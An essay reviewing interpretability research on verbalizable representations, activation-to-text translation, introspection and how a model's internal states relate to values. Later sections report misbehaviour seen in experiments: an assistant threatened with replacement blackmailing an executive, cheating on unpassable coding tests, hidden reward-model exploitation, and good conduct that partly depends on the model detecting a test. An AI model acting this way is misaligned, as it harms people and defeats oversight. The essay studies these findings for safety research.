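*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment on how much of a concept's representation a model needs to report the concept. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to tell them about a concept, recorded the activation just before it answered, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a part built from 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The first part, which lies in the J-space, typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

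In the main test, the model was asked to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby", the model named rugby. They repeated this across 14 categories, choosing new items that were not among the model's ten most probable answers, and counted a trial as a success if the new item reached the top five.

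| What the researchers exchanged | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

Even the 5% depended on the J-space. The remainder's effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values so that the concept could not re-enter the J-space.

The researchers made all the changes the same size, so the test shows that the J-space part points in the direction that matters for report, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its natural size. Variance is proportional to the square of length, so a part with 6% of the variance is naturally about a quarter as long as the whole vector (√0.06 ≈ 0.24).

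A similar split gave a less extreme result on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. Swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the J-space was held fixed.

### Why the remainder is not wordless thought

Variance measures the size of a signal, not how much information it carries about lightning, so the figure of about 93% does not show that this much of what a model thinks about lightning is beyond words. An activation recorded just before an answer may also reflect how the answer will begin, whether the concept's name is plural, and other details needed to write the answer.

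The researchers also compared sparse autoencoder features with the J-space and found that most lay outside it, and that those were mainly low-level syntactic and bookkeeping features. A linguist could describe many of these in a phrase, though the model may never have to produce such a description. The decoder's success on Llama suggests that the remainder may also hold the same concept a second time, in another format.

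None of this shows that the remainder contains only bookkeeping. We would expect the model to fail to report the remainder whether it is a wordless thought or a state that represents nothing about the concept. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find something the model does with the remainder that requires information about lightning and doesn't pass through the J-space.

### What a lens made of words can miss

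The J-lens can't show that a model lacks wordless concepts, because each of its vectors corresponds to a token in the model's vocabulary. Even if the model had such concepts, the results would be expressed only in terms of those tokens.

The lens even misses things that have ordinary names, registering blackmail only as the fragment "black" and photosynthesis as "phot". The researchers therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that the word would naturally continue, and the researchers averaged the activations at the point where the word would come next. They then corrected for what all the words had in common, which gave them a vector for each whole word. Swapping the vectors for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the vectors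 for the names' first fragments did not.

A further extension, the oracle lens, proposes short phrases without needing a list of them in advance. When a user mentioned having taken a dangerous amount of a painkiller, the lens produced the phrase "dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" before the model replied. On average, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's activations, after a rescaling that evened out the directions in which the activations vary most.

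Each larger vocabulary revealed content that a smaller one had missed, which is a reason to expect more. But all three methods produce words, so none of them can show whether there is content that people could learn only from examples. Gurnee and colleagues find some readouts they can't interpret, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts without single-token names, or content they have failed to recognise.

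They also ask why the J-space should consist of words. A language model acts only by producing tokens, so it may be efficient to keep intermediate results in a form close to the output. If so, they predict that language models that can also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. Another explanation they consider is that text models favour words because both their inputs and outputs are mostly words.

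The prediction is a reason to look for content that is hard to put into words in systems that produce something other than text. A visual workspace would not necessarily hold anything inexpressible, though, since people can roughly describe most pictures and can point to them.

### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it produces moves and evaluations but no words. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations, although it had never seen a human game.

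In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and several that it rejected. They then looked for a vector with few non-zero entries such that, move by move, activations in the preferred continuation lay further along the vector than activations in the rejected ones. They did not need to specify beforehand what the vector might represent.

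They kept only vectors that passed two further tests. First, a second network that lacked the concept had to learn to play such positions faster after studying examples of it. Examples chosen with a random vector gave no such benefit. Second, the vector had to draw on information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are massed against a weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn or piece and press the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which is slow but is the only way to keep the advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but they say such labels oversimplify.

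The researchers therefore taught the concepts by example. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that required a concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions to such positions, and then tried new ones. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

This is the best evidence in this area that a network can hold something useful that people have no ready word for. It is less clear whether the grandmasters acquired the concept or picked up a rule of thumb, such as that AlphaZero tends to play quiet moves most players would reject. Practice may also explain some of the gain, and four players are too few to say much about its size. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they test for one by checking whether it helps another player or program with a task. Someone who holds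 Evans's view would require more, such as evidence that a player could apply the idea to positions of a quite different type.

Other networks may also depart from human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Their tests detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". The drop could also occur because the later layers compute which move to play, and this may not require the concepts in an easily readable form.

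The same teaching method could help with the house-case direction. Researchers could show people the three stories, along with some that leave the direction inactive, and ask them to sort new ones. If people who had never seen an activation learned to sort the new stories by whether they activate the direction, they would have learned from examples what it responds to. But this match would be the only measure of success, whereas a chess player who has grasped a good idea can also expect to win more games.

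### Training a new word

John Hewitt, Been Kim and colleagues have proposed giving models new words. They add a token to the vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it at the network's input. The training examples pair requests containing the new word with replies that show the intended concept. They have trained words for properties such as flattery and the length of a reply.

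The researchers also ask the model what a new word means. To check the answer, they replace the word in a request with the model's description and see whether the replies change in the same way. Some synonyms the model gives pass this check even though people would see no connection in meaning. A word can therefore steer a model reliably without expressing anything to a human reader.

A trained word might also merely produce an effect in the model without expressing the content. The examples used to teach the word would have to come from the direction itself, as the AlphaZero examples came from AlphaZero. Otherwise, the word would represent whatever the researchers had in mind. The model would then have to be able to use the word in ordinary sentences. If researchers called the house-case pattern "florrowing", the model should be able to say whether the master florrowed the apprentice, and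 whether it would still be florrowing if the apprentice had known about the patent all along. People and the model could then discuss a content that people could previously only point to.

### Translating activations into prose

Two recent methods are meant to describe a model's activations in full sentences. One uses an activation oracle, a copy of a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, each oracle trained on about a million examples. In the version described in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle's prompt contains one placeholder for each token of the text the other model processed, and the researchers add the recorded activations at those positions. They can then ask the oracle, for instance, whether the text involves a betrayal.

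*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucinated answers and vagueness among the method's problems. A subtler problem is that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and base its answer on that text. One of the standard training tasks, predicting the tokens just before or after a stretch of activations, seems to encourage this. In the house case, the oracle might reconstruct the son's message and infer from it that he is taking advantage of his mother. Its answer would be true of the message, but researchers still wouldn't know whether the first model had noticed this.

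A natural-language autoencoder needs no questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that it consists of two adapted copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, writes a description z of an activation h. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Researchers train the pair to maximise

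cos(ĥ, h) = (ĥ · h) / (|ĥ| |h|)

which is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. Even a reconstruction of the wrong activation usually scores well above zero, because activations have a good deal in common. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore uses a corrected score,

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that they don't belong to. With invented numbers, a cosine of 0.85 and a floor of 0.70 give r = 0.5.

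### Whether reconstruction error measures what words omit

Even if words could express everything in an activation, a description might score only 0.5 because it is too short, because the verbalizer is badly trained, or because it omits bookkeeping that a patient writer could have described.

The score also gives more weight to larger components of the activation. In the experiment on verbal report, the part of a concept that determined what the model said made up about 6% of the concept's variance. If the same proportions held for the activation that an autoencoder describes, a description that captured everything except this part would reach a cosine of about 0.97 (√0.94), while one that captured only this part would reach about 0.24. The first description would look far more complete even though it omitted the part that determines what the model says.

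A high reconstruction score doesn't show that the description is true. The verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, so certain wordings can become a code that has little to do with their meaning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports cases where the reconstruction depends on a phrase whose content is false.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether an account that identifies an activation also describes it correctly. For 40 conversations, a scoring model compared the true account of an activation with eight accounts of other activations, and the true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account that differed only in one, two or four false claims, the true account scored higher 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Similarly, a fingerprint can identify one person among millions without showing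 whether he is tall. If the dispute in the house case were over whether the son was exploiting his mother or merely being tactless, a good reconstruction would do little to settle it.

Longer training can make the problem worse. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, descriptions become more useful for predicting what a model will do but contain more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions revealed hidden knowledge, showed that a hint had misled the model, or showed that the model had made something up without saying so. Scores on every test rose early in training, but extended training could lower some of them.

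Chen attributes part of the problem to rewarding a single best guess. If a description fits two very different activations, the safest guess lies midway between them, so a description that says "one or the other" can get the same reward as one that says "something in between". Chen's alternative trains the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that fit a description. In three families of models, it kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of confabulation. For the oracle lens, Gurnee and colleagues instead train the reconstructor in advance and then freeze it, so the lens's two parts can't develop a private code together. They suspect that this makes confabulation less likely, though the lens also reconstructs activations less accurately.

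These results suggest treating a fluent translation of an internal state into words as a hypothesis to test with interventions. They give no reason to think that whatever the translation fails to reconstruct is content that words cannot express.

### Asking the model about an injected concept

Researchers can also put a known pattern into a model's activations and ask the model what it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, they told Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected any. They made one pattern by subtracting the activations for a control text from those for text in capital letters. When they injected this pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed an unexpected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

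The model reported the injection immediately, before it had affected anything the model had written, so the model couldn't have inferred this from its own text. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 each detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought. Opus 4.1 also called the capital-letters pattern "overly intense", but the researchers warn that such details may be embellishments.

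Noticing a pattern is different from identifying it. An injected "love" pattern might simply make the model say "love", so the researchers first ask whether it detects anything. To answer yes, the model must register something about its own state. But as they point out, it may register only that the state is unusual, not what the state represents. The model could then truthfully report a thought but guess wrongly what the thought was about.

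A model can also name a concept that nobody injected. In a variant of the test, Gurnee and colleagues injected nothing but began Sonnet 4.5's reply for it with a claim to have detected an injected thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, so the model may have correctly named something in its J-space while wrongly claiming that it had been injected. The same study found that injecting the part of a concept vector outside the J-space produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

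If someone injected the house-case direction and the model reported a thought it couldn't name, the report could reflect either a wordless concept or just the detection of a disturbance. To find out which, researchers could also inject random directions of the same size, and ask the model each time which of several new stories its thought resembled. If it noticed the random directions just as often and chose stories at random, it would have detected only that something was odd. If the house-case direction reliably led it to choose stories in which someone takes advantage of another person's trust, it would have identified the content by example, even without a word for it.

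## What a model's internal states show about its values

If researchers established that the direction in the house case represents one person taking advantage of another's trust, they would know something about what the model can recognise, but not yet what it values. A crime novelist who understands why a lonely widow makes an easy victim might use that understanding to write a convincing swindler, to protect her aunt or to rob her.

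### Five claims about a value

People who say that a model values something may be making any of five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the house case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents a consideration as weighty | Some state marks the mother's dependence as bearing on what to write | The state tracks how much is at stake while the wording stays nearly the same |
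| The model represents it on behalf of a character or user | The state marks what the sister would object to, or what a swindler would look for | The state changes when researchers change whose point of view the text takes |
| The consideration moves the model | The mother's dependence affects the reply | Removing the state changes the reply in the way one would expect if that consideration were missing |
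| It moves the model stably | It affects replies in other conversations too | The intervention has similar effects across roles, languages and kinds of pressure, and whether or not the situation looks like a test |
| The model endorses it | The model accepts the mother's dependence as a good reason for care | The model can defend the reason, revises it only for good arguments, and acts accordingly |

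Some of these claims can be true of a model when others are false. A model may praise honesty on request even though honesty has no effect on its conduct. It may also be moved by something it would reject on reflection, as people are by flattery. When someone says that a friend values loyalty, they usually mean that loyalty moves her fairly stably and that she endorses it. A direction that researchers can only read from a model's activations doesn't support the claim that a value moves the model or that the model endorses it.

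### Understanding a concept and living by it

In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz (2025) distinguishes engaged from disengaged concept use. Roughly, people use a concept in an engaged way when they apply it in their own judgments and let it guide what they think and do. They use it in a disengaged way when they can follow how others apply it without sharing the outlook behind it. An atheist who studies a religious community may learn to predict which remarks its members will call blasphemous. She may avoid such remarks out of politeness, but she doesn't treat blasphemy itself as a reason to avoid them.

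Showing that a model's internal state has conceptual content doesn't show that the model cares about what the state represents. Queloz gives blasphemy as an example of a "thick" concept, which describes something and also typically gives people who use it reasons to act. Exploitation is another. Language models learn from text by people of nearly every outlook, so we should expect them to be good at disengaged use, which means using a concept without accepting those reasons. A model can explain what a duke would have considered an insult without being disposed to respond as the duke would. It could likewise understand exploitation without being disposed to oppose it, even if its grasp of the concept met every standard that Brandom or Evans might set.

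Queloz mainly asks whether people have good reasons to use the concepts they use. Someone can live by a concept such as chivalry for years without asking this. Engaged use of a concept requires being moved by it, but endorsing it in the fullest sense also requires considering whether it should have that influence.

Theories of desire also require more than representation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory explains desires through some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but consider the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. For them, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Models' behavior in games suggests that they may be, but doesn't settle the question.

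Goldstein and Levinstein discuss interpretationists, who ascribe a desire when doing so makes the best sense of what someone does, and representationalists, who look for an internal state with the right role. Neither group would ascribe a desire on the basis of one careful reply to the son. If the model wanted the mother to be safe, it should pursue that end by different means in different situations, for instance by suggesting an independent solicitor when the son asks about the deed and by telling the sister what to check when she writes.

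They also suggest that questions about representation mainly concern the network, whereas questions about dispositions concern the chatbot that developers build from it. The same network can write as a helpful assistant or as a swindler, so a disposition of the assistant need not be shared by every character the network can produce. Having a stable desire also wouldn't amount to endorsing it, since a smoker can want cigarettes every day and wish he didn't.

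### Whose alarm the model represents

The clearest evidence on whether a state belongs to the assistant or to someone it is reading about comes from research on emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. They found a direction for each emotion by subtracting average activations, then removed the main ways in which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. Each direction activated for its emotion in ordinary documents and in requests that implied the emotion without naming it.

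That last check matters because of an objection Keeman (2026) had raised a few weeks earlier in *Whether, Not Which*. Studies claiming to find "emotion circuits" had used texts in which explicit words signal the emotion, so the circuits might detect a word such as "devastated" instead of what has happened to someone. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* deals with this problem by using input texts that contain no emotion words.

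In one prompt, a cheerful user reports having taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol, says that all the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the higher dose, which is dangerous, raised activation along the "terrified" direction in later layers. Because the two versions differed by only one digit, the direction was not simply tracking alarming words or the user's mood.

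*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the same prompt to compare a finished assistant with its base model, the version trained only to predict text. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything.

| Model | Readout at 1,000 mg | Readout at 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | "pain", "now", "feels" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
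| Finished assistant | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |

The two models went on to give similar replies, but in the assistant, an assessment of the dose was already present while it was reading. The researchers found a similar pattern in nine prompts where a user mentioned a bereavement while asking about something practical. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" topped the readout in both models during the reply, but during the user's message they appeared more strongly in the finished assistant.

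This is good evidence that the assistant represents the dose as relevant to its response, and that later training brought this assessment forward. It isn't evidence of concern for the user, since a poisoner would also notice that the dose was dangerous.

Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which they chose the human's and the assistant's emotions independently. The model used nearly the same directions for the emotion of whoever was speaking, human or assistant, and a second set for the other party's emotion. Calling the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. One therefore can't tell from a high value along "afraid" whose fear it represents, though the researchers can't rule out further representations that are specific to the assistant.

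The researchers reject the conclusion that the assistant's reactions are only fiction. The model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever it uses to represent characters can also determine what it does. They are right that a reaction can affect the assistant's behavior even if the model uses the same machinery to represent other characters, but the shared machinery doesn't show that it does. To find out, researchers have to change the state and see what the assistant does.

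They also looked for a lasting emotional state that would show up even when a character talked about something else. A classifier trained on varied dialogues picked the character's emotion from fifteen options with 39% to 83% accuracy, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most contained little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. This failure is weak evidence about whether models have lasting values. An honest person isn't always thinking about honesty, and a model's disposition to be honest could similarly be stored in its weights and show up in activations only when it is relevant.

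### States that change what the model does

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between the activities in every ordered pair from a list of 64, and used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as chess ratings are calculated from game results. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583.

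They then pushed the activations along an emotion direction while the model read half of the activities. Pushing towards "blissful" raised those activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and pushing towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time after the first change and 15% after the second. Across 35 emotions, the effect of pushing along a direction closely tracked that direction's correlation with the model's original preferences (r = 0.85).

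Pushing the model's activations also changed more serious choices. In one test, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 played a company's AI assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Pushing its activations towards "desperate" by 5% of their average size raised this to 72%, while an equal push away from "desperate", or towards "calm", reduced it to zero. On coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating was about 5% with a push away from "desperate" and about 70% with a push towards it.

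In one of those coding tasks, pushing the model towards "desperate" made it cheat every time, but the transcript showed no clear sign of emotion, only a calm explanation of a bad solution. Pushing the model away from "nervous" also made blackmail more common, and it then expressed few of the moral reservations it usually expressed even when it resorted to blackmail.

These experiments show that states other than values can affect whether moral considerations prevail. They don't identify something the model cares about, because desperation is not a value. A person who lies when desperate may still have cared about honesty. An artificial push toward desperation may also be stronger than anything that would occur naturally, but even without one, versions of the blackmail scenario that produced more blackmail also tended to produce higher readings along the "desperate" direction. A claim that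 honesty stably influences the model therefore has to specify under what conditions.

### An objection that the model doesn't voice

A consideration may also appear in a model's activations without determining what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which reasonable people differ, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices. Where it had a clear preference, they then started its answer with the option it had rejected. Immediately after this imposed choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout. The model still argued for the imposed option in 88% of cases. In another 11% it stopped, and in the one remaining case it changed course, but only to say that it had no preferences.

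The word "BUT" appeared much less when the researchers imposed the option that the model preferred, which suggests that it didn't just reflect an awareness that the question has two sides. It was also much weaker in the base model, after false statements, and when the imposed choice didn't suit a third person, such as a campaigner against high living costs choosing more expensive food. In those last two situations, the model usually corrected itself or stopped, and it argued for the imposed answer only 3% of the time, so "BUT" isn't just a sign that the model is about to contradict something.

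The best explanation is that the model registers a departure from its own preference. The preference guided the model's answer when it chose freely, but supplying the first few words of the answer was usually enough to override it. The 88% therefore shows that the preference wasn't firm, but it doesn't show that the preference was unreal, because a student who argues an assigned side in a debate may still keep her own opinion.

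### Aims that training has planted

Monitoring would be easier if a model's internal states showed signs of its aims even during ordinary tasks. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such signs in two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave.

One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. Its developers had fine-tuned it on documents describing ways to cheat, rewarded it on coding tasks, and then given it safety training, which removed only part of the problem. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a function that checks credit-card numbers, and started each reply for it with the word "I". The readout contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which were almost entirely absent from the readout of a normally trained model. This signal did not appear on requests unrelated to coding,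 where the model also behaved well.

But the words had already appeared after the model was fine-tuned on the documents, before it had received any reward for cheating. They might have shown an intention to cheat, or only that the model had learned to associate coding requests with the cheating described in the documents. The signal grew when the model was rewarded on coding tasks and shrank after safety training, which fits an intention to cheat better. Still, words that appear before cheating has been rewarded are weak evidence of such an intention.

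Developers had trained the other model to get high scores from the automatic judges that rate replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The judges supposedly gave higher scores to replies with certain quirks, such as chocolate in recipes. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words in the readout when someone asked this model for a banana bread recipe, but also when asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in the readout from a comparison model without the hidden aim.

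An auditor who didn't know about that training would probably notice the words but might misinterpret them. "Bias" could mean that the model was exploiting a judge's bias or that it was trying to avoid being biased itself. The readout shows which topics are active but not the model's attitude toward them.

### Good behaviour that depends on spotting a test

The finished version of Sonnet 4.5 never committed blackmail in 180 trials of a scenario like the one above. In 71% of them, it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in 3% of its responses and attempted blackmail in 13 trials (7%).

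The model still declined in the great majority of trials, usually because it considered blackmail wrong whatever its own situation. This is some of the best evidence here that a moral consideration continues to influence the model when circumstances change. The 13 failures show that the model's suspicion that it was being tested had also helped keep it from blackmail. However, words such as "fake" and "sham" might also help a model think about dishonesty, so removing their vectors may have weakened that thinking as well as its awareness of being tested.

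### From stated principles to conduct

The experiment that bears most directly on endorsement is the one in which Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to reflect when interrupted. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin ten thousand tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for training, stopped it partway through each one, and added a question, such as whether there were principles it should be thinking about. The researchers showed Haiku twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write the answers. They then deleted the principles from the training examples and trained the model only on the answers.

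The researchers tested the trained model without asking it to reflect. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had looked for a software bug, failed to find one, and created one by editing the code. The model then had to report on progress, and a grader scored its report from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. Another test used 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions hid a deceptive purpose, such as exaggerating legal risks so that a firm could charge more. Scores ranged from 0, for refusing and telling the user about the hidden purpose, to 1, for serving it.

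| Average score | Before training | After training | Before training, ethical directions removed | After training, ethical directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The researchers removed the directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active during training. On the fabricated bugs, this reduced the gap that training had created between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03. Removing the same directions from the untrained model had no effect, so they weren't simply necessary for writing an honest report.

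On the deceptive roles, the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Both the trained and untrained models became worse, so the untrained model had evidently already made some use of these directions. Most of the advantage that training gave on this test must therefore depend on something else. The researchers suggest concepts missing from their list of ethical words, or changes the lens can't detect.

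These results don't yet show endorsement. The model learned to produce reflections in a certain style, and the same method might also work with principles about protecting a company's reputation. Being taught its principles doesn't rule out endorsement, just as it doesn't for children. But a person who endorses honesty can also explain when tact should limit it, and a good argument changes her mind more readily than a bad one. To test for endorsement, researchers would need to challenge the principles and see whether any revision in the model's answers carried over to its conduct.

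### The five claims and the son's request

In the invented house case, removing the direction makes the model write a cheerful note with no questions, which is evidence that the direction affects the reply. Nobody has yet varied what the mother stands to lose. Researchers could give her a second home in one version of the message and a damp caravan in another, keeping the other wording the same. If the activation and the care in the reply both changed with her circumstances, the direction would probably represent something about how much is at stake for her.

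To find out whose concern it is, researchers could ask the model for a chapter of a novel in which the son thinks his mother is easy to take advantage of. The direction might remain active because the novelist, like the assistant, has to keep track of the mother's trust. But its effect should differ, perhaps making the son in the novel more cunning, while protecting the mother in the assistant's own reply. If it made the son kinder instead, it would look more like a general push towards gentle prose.

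Showing that the model's care is stable would require many more conversations. The model might become less careful when it acts for a removal firm, when the son has been friendly for an hour, or when the request is the fiftieth routine letter that day. Its low preference for defrauding elderly people is only indirectly relevant, because the activity on that list was explicitly described as fraud, whereas the son's message doesn't mention it.

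The son could also test whether the model endorses its concern for his mother. He might make a serious argument about privacy, that an assistant has no business questioning his family's decisions, or give a poor excuse, that old people don't need much space. A model that endorsed its concern might ask fewer questions after hearing the privacy argument, but it shouldn't give way to the excuse. If it gave way equally to both, the concern would be influencing its behavior without the model endorsing it.

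### What each view of content changes

On the strict view, having a value requires being able to answer for it, so the direction isn't one of the model's values. Reading activations would still help check whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that drive its behaviour. An auditor who holds this view would learn most from the reflection training and least from the overdose prompt.

McDowell thinks that seeing what a situation requires already involves being motivated to do it, so he would be reluctant to describe the unvoiced "BUT" as a clear moral perception that failed to affect the answer. Many of the imposed choices weren't moral ones, though. An auditor who followed McDowell would pay more attention to what stands out to a model before it replies than to how well it justifies the reply afterwards.

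If concepts are abilities to recombine, a model's value covers only the cases that its concept covers. If the house-case direction worked only within families, a developer could say that the model cares about betrayal within families, but saying that it opposes exploitation in general would be misleading.

A model with a nonconceptual state might be consistently careful with people like the mother without understanding what is wrong with how they are treated. An honest description of the state would list the cases that affect it and how strongly, without committing to a name for the value. The model couldn't endorse its concern in the strong sense until it had some way of thinking about what it was concerned with. A sceptic would not call the state concern, but could still accept that removing the direction makes the replies worse.

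The experimental results are the same on all these views, but the views differ on what a researcher may call the value and how far beyond the tested cases that name justifies generalising.

### What an inventory of values could miss

If an auditor listed a model's values by collecting the moral words in its readouts, the list would be incomplete and would probably contain mistakes. A label such as "exploitation" may come from the auditor's understanding of the cases and attribute to the model a concept it lacks. The list would also omit the house-case direction, which has no word. Similarly, in the deceptive roles, a list of 63 ethical and reflective words left most of the training's advantage unexplained.

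Practice can also keep a model's values from appearing in the readout. A model that has declined thousands of fraudulent requests might decline the next one without any ethical word appearing there, much as it can break a line at the right width without any number word appearing. Similarly, an experienced nurse may draw a curtain for a patient without thinking about dignity, but that doesn't mean she doesn't value it.

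Gurnee and colleagues warn that training might also reinforce a harmful behaviour until it becomes automatic and no longer passes through the J-space, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. The absence of worrying or ethical words there is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks the corresponding values. Researchers could suppress the J-space and check whether the model still treats the mother carefully. If it did, its care would depend mainly on states that the lens can't read.

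### Whether prediction and intervention are enough

A developer might reasonably say that the philosophy doesn't matter. If an activation predicts that a model is about to cheat, and changing it prevents the cheating, it is useful whether or not it is a concept. The emotion experiments support this view, because Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels desperate, and their results would be just as useful if it didn't.

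The argument is convincing for familiar kinds of request. A developer doesn't need a theory of concepts to use a monitor that reliably flags dangerous replies to messages like the son's. The argument is less convincing for unfamiliar requests, where the developer has no record of success and must rely on a view about what the activation represents. In the house case, the activation might represent "someone is taking advantage of her" or "someone may complain about this reply", and both readings could predict the same behaviour in every test so far. They would predict different behaviour if the mother had no other relatives and the son added that nobody else would ever read the note.

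Interventions carry the same risk, since a developer who strengthened the direction to make the model kinder might instead make it better at protecting itself from complaints. To avoid this, the developer needs to know what would make the activation misrepresent the mother, but doesn't have to decide whether its content is conceptual.

That further question matters when people want to reason with a model as well as control it. If the model's care for the mother is only a graded response, a developer can turn it up or down. If its care depends on a concept of what the son may be doing to her, someone can also point out that the mother planned the move herself, and the model can change its mind for that reason.
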